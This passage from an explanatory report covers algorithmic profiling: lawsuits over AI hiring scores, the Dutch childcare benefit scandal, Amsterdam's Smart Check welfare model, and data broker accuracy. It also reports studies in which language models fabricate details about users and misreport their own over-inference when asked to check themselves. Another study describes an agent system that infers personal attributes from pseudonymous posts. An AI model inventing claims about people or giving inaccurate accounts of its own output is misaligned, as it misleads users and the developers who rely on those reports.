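The duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy may help applicants more. An applicant could submit the same résumé in two formats and ask for both reports. If the scores differed, she would have good evidence that at least one was wrong, without having to show which. Rhea and colleagues used the same reasoning in a study of 94 people. Courts would still have to decide whether the duty to follow such procedures covers a prediction as well as the facts behind it.

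It is also unclear when an employer has rejected someone "because of" a score, since recruiters may never open the files at the bottom of the list. The plaintiffs therefore argue that a lower ranking is itself an adverse action, which would require notice before the ranking took effect. If the court agrees, an employer with thousands of applicants would have to give most of them a copy of a report and time to respond, so the case could change hiring substantially.

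### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large maker of human resources software, in federal court in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. He relies partly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, whatever its maker intended.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed. Karasik, Maatman and Schaller read the ruling as a sign that vendors, as well as the employers they serve, may be liable (*California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which similar applicants can choose to join (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective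 Action for Discrimination Claim*, 2025).

On 22 June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state, because Workday designs and runs the tools there. Mills adds that the law could therefore cover screening for jobs elsewhere. According to Duane Morris, a law firm that follows the case, the judge dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes to the complaint that she had permitted. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. In these rulings she decided which claims can go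 forward, and did not find that the tools discriminated.

If Kistler wins her lawsuit, applicants could see their reports and correct factual errors, but the ruling would not settle whether match scores are any good. A win for Mobley would establish that a screening tool was unlawful, though individual applicants might never learn their own results. His case also needs evidence about thousands of people, which no applicant could gather alone.

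Mobley's approach lets a court examine whether a hiring tool is valid, at least in claims about race. Once plaintiffs show that a practice disadvantages a racial group, the defendant can argue under federal law that the practice is related to the job, which requires evidence that the tool measures something relevant. But if a personality score varied at random for applicants of every race and age, no group would do worse than another, and the claim would fail however arbitrary the score was.

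In June 2026 the US Justice Department argued in a memo that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the disparate impact doctrine remains valid and that they would enforce it under their own laws, Mills reports.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and ten business days' notice to candidates, since July 2023. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the city began to issue real fines in 2026. These audits compare how different groups fare, so a tool that chose applicants at random would, on average, treat every group alike and pass. Rhea and colleagues had warned that auditors who take their scope from the law are likely to miss important risks, such as unreliable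 scores.

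## Dutch welfare fraud scores

New York's bias audits at least require someone to compare how a tool treats different groups. The Dutch tax authority began scoring childcare benefit claims by computer in 2013 without first assessing the risk of discrimination, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The treatment of parents who claimed the benefit brought down the government in January 2021. Meanwhile, Amsterdam was developing its own score for welfare applications and tried to take the precautions the tax authority had neglected.

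### How the tax authority chose files to check

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households received it in 2020. The tax authority pays it in advance, before checking the claim, and recovers any overpayment, usually long afterwards. This system relies on trust and is easy to abuse. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Officials had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and the case strengthened that focus. This history comes from the July 2020 report of the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

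The tax authority scored claims with what it called the risk classification model. Its developers compared past claims that officials had judged correct with those judged incorrect, and a new claim scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Staff checked the claims that the model selected. The model predicted whether a claim was inaccurate, which Amnesty International criticises in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) as a poor stand-in for fraud. Britain's benefits department also chose to predict inaccurate claims.

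One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. A low income combined with a large claim also raised a family's score, which affected single parents in particular. The model adjusted itself as it processed more claims, without anyone programming the changes.

Nationality was somewhat relevant to whether a claim was valid, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using it in the model was discriminatory and unnecessary, since a less intrusive method would have worked. The regulator made the same finding about staff's separate use of nationality to look for organised fraud. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept data on Dutch parents' second nationalities. Computable reported that the tax authority should have erased that data in January 2014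 and was later fined €2.75 million.

### Who accused the parents

People often say that an algorithm falsely accused some 30,000 parents of fraud. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) comes close to saying this when it describes racial profiling in the algorithm's design and then tens of thousands of false accusations "as a result". The Pulitzer Center's investigative article *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

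These numbers cover the whole scandal, and the score was only one part of it. The score selected files for officials to examine, and the officials made the accusations. Because staff also used nationality in their separate search for organised fraud, some families could have come under suspicion whatever their score. In the study behind the press release, Amnesty International is more careful, calling the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and saying that it does not attribute all the harm to the discrimination it describes.

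Much of the harm came after a file had been selected. Officials treated parents as fraudsters for a missing signature on a childcare contract, or for paying their share of the costs late or incompletely. Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, such a mistake could cost a family the whole benefit instead of only the amount in doubt. The tax authority demanded immediate repayment in a single sum. Families fell into debt, some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke down.

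Officials also had a financial reason to be harsh, because the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost. The national ombudsman called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and a government advisory committee later concluded that the benefits department had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement.

The model did some harm directly, because the tax authority suspended the benefits of the parents the model selected, and parents without Dutch citizenship were more likely to be selected. But the repayment rule and the officials largely determined how much families lost. An unbiased score would have exposed a different group of families to the same repayment demands. If officials had asked only for the disputed amount, many selected families would have faced a delay and a request for documents.

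### Why parents could not contest the accusation

A childcare claim is about past events, so contracts, invoices and bank statements can show whether it is correct. That gave these parents an advantage over a prisoner with a high risk score, who cannot prove that he will stay out of trouble. But the authority did not tell them what they had to disprove. It asked for more evidence, and when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, it often did not answer.

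The people being scored did not know they had a score. Officials who used the model could not see which facts had produced a particular result, so they could not have explained it even if they had wanted to. Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about the model.

After a tip-off in April 2017, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax authority about its use of nationality. In July the tax authority replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits department admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax authority had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek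 van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The regulator needed two years to get a correction even though it could demand documents and inspect computer systems, so a parent writing letters had little chance of getting one.

The state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, according to the state secretary's later letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). In January 2021, the cabinet announced a fixed amount of compensation. Amnesty International objected that it ignored individual circumstances and offered nothing for the discrimination itself.

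### Smart Check

Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of everyone who applied for welfare. The city also used a scorecard, later abandoned, that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. By 2019, when the city began designing Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

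The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. According to the Pulitzer Center, it projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Smart Check was meant to make the first decision, previously made by a caseworker, about which applications to refer for investigation.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, had fought for more than a year to get similar records elsewhere, but Amsterdam immediately released its documents, code and several versions of the model.

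Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. In its simplest form, with s for the score and x₁ to x₁₅ for the features,

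log(s / (1 − s)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The city could therefore say how much each feature had raised or lowered a person's score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one investigator would first check whether a flag was justified, a second would carry out the investigation, and an employee of another department would decide whether to grant the benefit.

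This design removed several of the faults in the tax authority's model but gave applicants little more to contest. An applicant could learn that having several registered addresses had raised her score, but if the addresses were right, she had nothing to correct. She could clear herself only by going through the investigation, which the city had wanted to spare honest applicants.

### Learning from people already under suspicion

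The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Any prejudice among the staff who assigned the labels could therefore pass into the model.

These records also differed greatly from the applications that the model would later screen. Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on the first group will overestimate the risk in the second unless someone corrects for the difference. If q is the base rate in training and p the base rate in use, the standard correction is

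true odds = s / (1 − s) × [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. With q at 50% and p at 7%, the corrected odds are about 0.096, or a probability of roughly 9%. To select applicants with an actual chance of at least 56% of needing investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

This calculation is only a rough guide. The 7% figure is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true share worth investigating. The formula also assumes that sound applications look the same in both sets of records, and that faulty ones do too. That is doubtful because one set contains only people already chosen for investigation. Still, the calculation shows why a threshold that worked in training could flag far too many people in use.

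### The same errors under different measures

Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
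| Worth investigating, according to investigators | 47% | 60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures. It flagged them more often, and among applicants with sound applications, it was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. As with COMPAS, the base rates differ between the groups, so an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures at once.

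The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse calls this the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real damage and that the burden should fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and overlooked its effect on vulnerable groups.

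The city's measure is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group whose applications are sound. If that share is smaller in one group, honest applicants in that group can face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged even when the measure is the same for both groups. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70%, with the base rates in the table unchanged, about 34% of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

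The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more severely, some of the 60% had done nothing that would have counted against a Dutch applicant, and the table understates how often the model was wrong about non-Dutch applicants.

### Changing the weight of past cases

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model did not prevent this, presumably because other features carried some of the same information.

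The caseworkers were biased too, in a different direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than others. Organisations rarely measure their existing process before replacing it, and without this comparison the city would have had no standard for judging the model.

To correct the model, its developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among applications labelled sound. This weakened the link in the training data between faulty applications and non-Western nationality, or any feature associated with it.

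In tests, this removed almost all of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. The Pulitzer Center reports that in internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The developers had not tried to correct other biases. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity grew after the change.

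Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting the model for migrants in general might leave it unfair to migrant women, and that correcting it for migrant women might leave it unfair to those in particular postcodes. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly, and each contains fewer people on whom to test the model.

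The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. It dropped some variables, including age, because of the council's objections. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city went ahead even though the council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm that examined everyone was disproportionate.

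### The live pilot

In 2023 Smart Check began screening real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register, but between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with real consequences.

Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

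| Who or what selected the files | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Smart Check also failed to do what the city built it for. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were about as likely as before to find a real problem. Lighthouse points out that the threshold was probably too low, because the share of cases worth investigating was much higher in the training data than among real applications. Raising the threshold would have been easy and would have led to fewer wrong flags.

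The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played some part. In an invented example with 800 men and 800 women, if the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. A difference that large could easily arise even if the model treated both groups alike, so a pilot of 1,600 applications can establish little about a gap of this size. The same caution applies to the hope, after the earlier tests, that the bias had gone. More testing might have settled the question, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months, but real applicants would have been exposed to the errors during that time.

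Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for Amsterdam's social policy, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse, so the journalists designed tests, city staff ran them, and the city returned totals for each group. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but they had to trust the totals. The city also could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they led to the same conclusions. Because the totals covered one characteristic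 at a time, such as sex or citizenship, Lighthouse could not use them to test de Zwart's point about migrant women.

Comparisons with caseworkers during the pilot are even weaker. Lighthouse writes that the model replaced the old process entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model. Either way, the city had to judge the pilot partly against earlier measurements of its staff.

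After the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said it was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Ending the pilot was still reasonable, because the model had not done better than the caseworkers and had sent more people to investigators. But the caseworkers' bias remained uncorrected, and applicants still could not know why a caseworker had found their file suspicious.

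### What benefit recipients think

Surveys suggest that many recipients share the distrust felt by members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, though the members may not speak for all recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human official who would take longer to decide a benefit claim, for example eight weeks, and an AI system that would decide sooner but with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting it.

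Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for a faster decision. Benefit recipients were significantly less willing to do so, although they stood to gain most from a quick payment. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at predicting what non-recipients thought.

Telling people they could appeal to a human official raised their trust slightly, but recipients remained opposed. Many of the British participants said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate.

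The survey is only indirect evidence about Dutch welfare applicants, because its choices were hypothetical and concerned decisions on claims, whereas Smart Check selected claims for investigation. Amsterdam asked the people affected but overrode their answer. The survey still matters for governments that measure public support with a general poll, because recipients are a minority and the majority's view would hide theirs.

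### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called on all states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover simple rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even where a person makes the final decision. Amnesty also called on authorities to stop using such systems until the ban takes effect. A month earlier, a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

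Under human rights law, a government that treats groups differently on grounds such as ethnicity needs an objective justification. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the government must also show that profiling achieves it and that the benefit outweighs the harm. Amnesty holds that profiling cannot pass this test. People from disadvantaged groups are over-represented in welfare records and have often faced more checks, so a model trained on those records will direct more checks at them.

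Amnesty also argues that nobody can measure welfare fraud well enough to train a model on it. A bank can quickly get a reliable answer about a suspicious credit card payment by asking the customer whether she made it, but establishing whether a welfare claimant lied may take years and a court case. In a press statement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), Amnesty goes further and says that the data needed to predict fraud or crime accurately "does not and will never exist".

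Governments answer that they cannot investigate everyone, and that well-chosen checks disturb fewer honest people. Amsterdam made this case for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, and added that catching mistakes early would stop people from building up debts. The best figures come from the Dutch agency that pays student grants, which used a profile to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for students living away from their parents. Its checks found a problem in 28 to 39% of the students the profile selected, compared with 3.6 to 3.8% of students selected at random.

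Amnesty correctly replies that more than 60% of the students whom the profile selected had done nothing wrong, but the same objection applies more strongly to random checks, which found nothing wrong in about 96% of cases. At these rates, finding 100 wrongly claimed grants would have meant checking about 160 to 260 honest students with the profile, or more than 2,500 at random. Amnesty names well-designed random sampling as a possible alternative to profiling, so the number of honest people checked cannot be its main objection.

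Its argument about who bears the burden of checks is stronger. Random checks are equally likely to select any student, whereas the profile used type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests such systems, found no statistical support for using education type or age. Distance had predictive value, but it was also closely linked to whether a student had a migration background. The education ministry concluded that the system was discriminatory but maintained that it was effective, and on these figures both may be true. Detecting more wrong claims does not necessarily reduce their number, and Amnesty argues that governments should have to show a reduction.

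Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions. Amnesty would rather prevent errors through simpler procedures, help desks and plain-language guidance, and would allow fraud investigations only with concrete evidence against the individual. Neither profiling nor a caseworker's hunch would meet that standard, so Amsterdam would have to change the process it returned to after dropping Smart Check.

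## Profiles built by advertisers, data brokers and AI assistants

When Amsterdam's investigators looked into a flagged application, they found out whether the flag was right. A company that sells advertisers a list of likely car buyers has little reason to check whether the people on it planned to buy a car, and those people may never learn that they are listed.

### How a commercial profile is assembled

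Websites, apps and shops record what people look at and buy. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, obtain many of these records and add others, such as address lists and public registers. A broker combines records about the same person by matching details they share, for example an email address, a phone number or an identifier stored in a browser. It may also link devices that regularly use the same internet connection.

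A model then estimates the missing details. If a broker knows some people's ages from a form they filled in, it can fit a model that predicts age from browsing and use it to estimate everyone else's. Advertisers pay to reach people in the resulting categories, called segments, such as "men aged 25 to 54" or "interested in travel".

Lenders use pooled data too. Experian helps banks and lenders judge risk, and in October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority fined its Dutch branch €2.7 million. According to the privacy blogger Dissent (2025), in *Experian fined $3.2 million for mass-collecting personal data*, the authority found that Experian had improperly used personal data from public and private sources and had not informed the people concerned.

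A segment can be wrong because the model misjudged someone or because the broker attached another person's records to her, as can easily happen when a family shares a laptop. Suppose that a share m of the matches are right, that people with correctly matched records have the advertised property with probability a, and that wrongly matched people have it only as often as the general population, p. Then

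share of the segment with the property = m · a + (1 − m) · p

If 70% of matches are right, 80% of correctly matched people have the property assigned to them, and wrong matches are random people, a segment of men would be about 71% male. For a property that only 5% of people have, about 58% of the segment would have it, so wrong matches reduce accuracy more for rare categories.

### Checking the categories against people

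*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports three field tests covering more than 90 segments from 19 data brokers. On average, the brokers' data identified men correctly about 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Buying a segment raised the chance of reaching the right kind of person by 0 to 77% compared with choosing people at random. If a quarter of the population has an attribute, more than half the people in a segment will lack it even with a 77% gain. The researchers concluded that segments were often not worth their price unless the advertising space was expensive.

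*Auditing Offline Data Broker Information via Facebook's Advertising System* (Venkatadri and colleagues, 2019) examined the information brokers held about people's offline lives. At the time, Facebook let advertisers select people by attributes from six brokers in seven countries, and it had linked more than 90% of its American accounts to broker data. The researchers targeted ads at particular attributes and asked 183 American volunteers whether the attributes were accurate. At least 40% were not accurate at all, and financial information could also be badly wrong. Facebook ended these partnerships in 2018, so the result describes the brokers of that period, and volunteers recruited online may differ from other people.

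A later audit, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), found in five field tests with 15 brokers that people with higher incomes, or living in richer areas, were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. The researchers linked this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own.

An advertiser loses very little when it shows a razor ad to the wrong person. A wrong gender or age is one of the easiest inferences for that person to refute, since she knows the answer and can document it. But she would first have to find out which of many brokers hold a profile of her, and correcting one profile would leave the others unchanged.

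### What language models add to three facts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can store information about a user and use it in later conversations. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested how much of what models write about a user has any basis in what the user told them. They invented 150 people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and gave the models only three facts about each. One was a software engineer at a Seattle start-up who had gone rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat had knocked over her morning coffee.

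Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the user and sorted the claims into four classes. There were 143,616 claims, about 13 per answer. The shares in the table are averages across the twelve models.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | Share |
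|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Enjoys rock climbing, from a post about a climbing trip | 26% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | May be a night owl, from watching a series until 4 a.m. | 33% |
| Stereotype | An assumption about a group | Has a modern, functional flat, because she is a software engineer | 11% |
| Fabricated | None | Wants a partner who shares her passion for adventure | 31% |

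Sun and colleagues count the last two classes as over-inference. It made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model, and averaged 42%, or five to six claims per answer.

These percentages do not measure how often the models were wrong, because the judge had to base its labels only on the three facts, even when the person's full profile confirmed the claim. A true guess about an engineer's flat, for example, still counts as a stereotype. The labels seem fairly dependable, though the team used only one judge and one human to check it. The human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

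Some of the tasks also called for guesses. In answers to "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", 58% of the claims were over-inference, though few users would mistake such a description for knowledge. The rate was 48% for recommendation letters, which the prompt required to be convincing, mostly because the models invented achievements. The 27% rate for gift suggestions is more troubling, because a model could have kept to the hobbies the user had mentioned.

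How much the models added depended on the three facts. Over-inference was 45% for people who fitted common expectations about their occupation and 37% for people who did not, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The gap appeared in all twelve models. Most of it came from stereotyped claims, which fell from 12.7% to 7.6%, presumably because no common stereotype fits people in the second group.

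The researchers also asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and to explain each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. An unsupported claim is not necessarily incorrect, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the form of the request matters a great deal. An assistant that writes a cautious list when asked for evidence may still put unsupported details into a letter.

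### Asking a model to check its own claims

A developer might filter out such claims by having the model review them before storing them. To test this, the researchers had every model sort its own claims into the same four classes after each task. For five of the models, the table compares the over-inference rate from this self-review with the rate the outside judge found.

| Model | Self-reported | Found by the judge |
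|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

Across all twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, several from the same companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Still, Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference and had the most, and the evidence is enough to rule out choosing the safest model by its own report.

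Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ mainly in how strictly they apply the labels. A lenient model labels nearly all its inferences reasonable, which lowers its reported rate without changing what it writes.

Within one model, answers with a high self-reported rate of over-inference also tended to be those where the judge found more of it than usual for that model. The AUC for this test ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, little better than chance, to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. A developer could use the self-check to decide which answers need a closer look, but would have to calibrate it against an outside judge for each model.

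### Inferring attributes from hundreds of posts

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines profiling based on far more than three facts, where someone uses a language model to analyze everything a person has posted under a pseudonym. The system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One plans the work, one downloads posts, one extracts personal details from them, and one removes duplicates and contradictions. The agents work through about ten posts at a time and give supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each inference.

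The clues can be as slight as a comment about whether someone would fit into a small sports car, which gives an idea of his height. The system produced an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users, including details of their health, finances and relationships.

Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these attributes and found no errors among those with a confidence score of 4 or 5, which made up 98% of the total. The users' real identities were unknown, so the check shows only that the inferences fitted the posts. The researchers note that someone may write about living in Seattle like a local without ever having lived there.

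Better evidence comes from people whose details are known. The team collected posts by 220 Twitter users, including the 100 most-followed individuals, privacy researchers and doctoral students, and masked names, places and numbers in them. Depending on the model and the group, 82% to 91% of the inferred attributes were right. The team checked the inferences about academics against their home pages, but for the celebrities it relied on GPT-4's information about each person.

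A third test used invented users with known attributes. The table shows how often the system inferred each attribute correctly, compared with a simpler method that gave GPT-4 all of a user's text at once.

| Attribute | GPT-4, all text at once | AutoProfiler with GPT-4 | AutoProfiler with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74% | 95% | 98% |
| Sex | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Place of birth | 89% | 92% | 95% |
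| Relationship status | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Location | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Education | 73% | 81% | 84% |
| Age | 70% | 81% | 85% |
| Income level | 68% | 76% | 79% |

GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, and current models may well do better. The models' results were far better than those for the brokers' segments, though the tests are not directly comparable. The models also did well on occupation and location because these facts shape what people write about and have correct answers. That is not true of everything in a profile, and the study provides no similar evidence about honesty, diligence or future behaviour.

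Profiling a Twitter user with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while one of the researchers took about an hour by hand. A stranger could therefore afford to profile thousands of people. This raises a different concern from the one about brokers, because an accurate inference can do more harm than a wrong one to a person who writes under a pseudonym.

To see whether the profiles could reveal identities, the researchers took the ten Reddit users whose attributes seemed most identifying and searched for them on LinkedIn. They narrowed each search to at most five people. One user's location, occupation, education and gender matched a single LinkedIn profile, which also fitted the inferred age and language. The researchers did not contact any users, so they could not confirm the match.

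Errors add up in such a search. With GPT-4's accuracy on the invented users, and assuming that errors in different attributes are unrelated, the chance that location, occupation, education and sex are all right is

0.88 × 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.94 ≈ 0.64

With GPT-5, the probability that every filter keeps the right person is about 0.70. In roughly a third of searches, at least one filter would therefore exclude that person, and any single remaining match would be somebody else.

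Du and colleagues suggest that AutoProfiler could help criminal profilers, who try to work out an offender's personality and behaviour, by capturing relevant traits quickly. Their experiments didn't test this use, because they measured attributes such as age and occupation in people with no known connection to any crime. An investigator who trusted the result might investigate an innocent person, who would have no idea why.

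Their other proposal, to use the same software to warn people what a draft post would reveal, is easier to support. The writer could judge the inference herself, and a false alarm would take her only a moment to consider.

### What a user can delete

ChatGPT lets users read the memories it has stored about them, delete individual entries and switch the feature off. The job applicants whom Humantic scored had less control, since they were unlikely even to know about their profiles. These settings give ChatGPT users real control over what it stores, but much less over what it infers about them.

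Suppose an assistant has stored that a user is a software engineer, which she told it, and that she lives in a minimalist flat, which it inferred. If she deletes the entry about the flat, her next request about her home can produce the same claim, because the assistant still has her occupation and the model still associates engineers with minimalist flats. If she also deletes her occupation, a question about a programming error may be enough for the assistant to infer it again. The model learned the association in training, and no setting in her account changes it.

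Telling the assistant that she lives in a farmhouse should work better, because it gives the model evidence against the stereotype. But she has to give the company more personal information to correct a guess.

Even that may not remove the old entry. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had each model update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. One still listed "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it, although the instructions allowed this.

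The models also had instructions to keep earlier entries otherwise, so the growth is partly due to the setup. Two of the smaller models instead discarded most of their entries each round. But if an assistant does accumulate entries, a user who wanted to check the record would have to read more than a hundred statements, most of which she never made.

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry as stated by the user, inferred from a named piece of evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could then treat unsupported entries as guesses, and the user would know which ones to check first. They have not tested whether these labels reduce over-inference.

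People who post in public have even less control. Du and colleagues, who built AutoProfiler, masked names, places, organisations and numbers in celebrities' tweets, and GPT-4 could still name the author from the inferred profile in 92% of cases, compared with 98% for the original text. GPT-4 had been told to expect a famous person, so the figure would be lower for most people, but the small difference shows that identification depended little on the details that privacy tools remove. The researchers therefore recommend that platforms let users hide or regularly delete old posts and limit how many posts outsiders can download, though neither step would recover copies already made.

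### Debt collectors

Such profiles can also affect who is pressed to pay debts. On 29 October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned about debt collectors' growing use of algorithms and AI, after examining a sample of agencies. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that the agencies use AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for a debtor's contact details, bank details, business information or social media activity. Place of residence, credit score and payment history help determine whom staff approach first, according to Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026).

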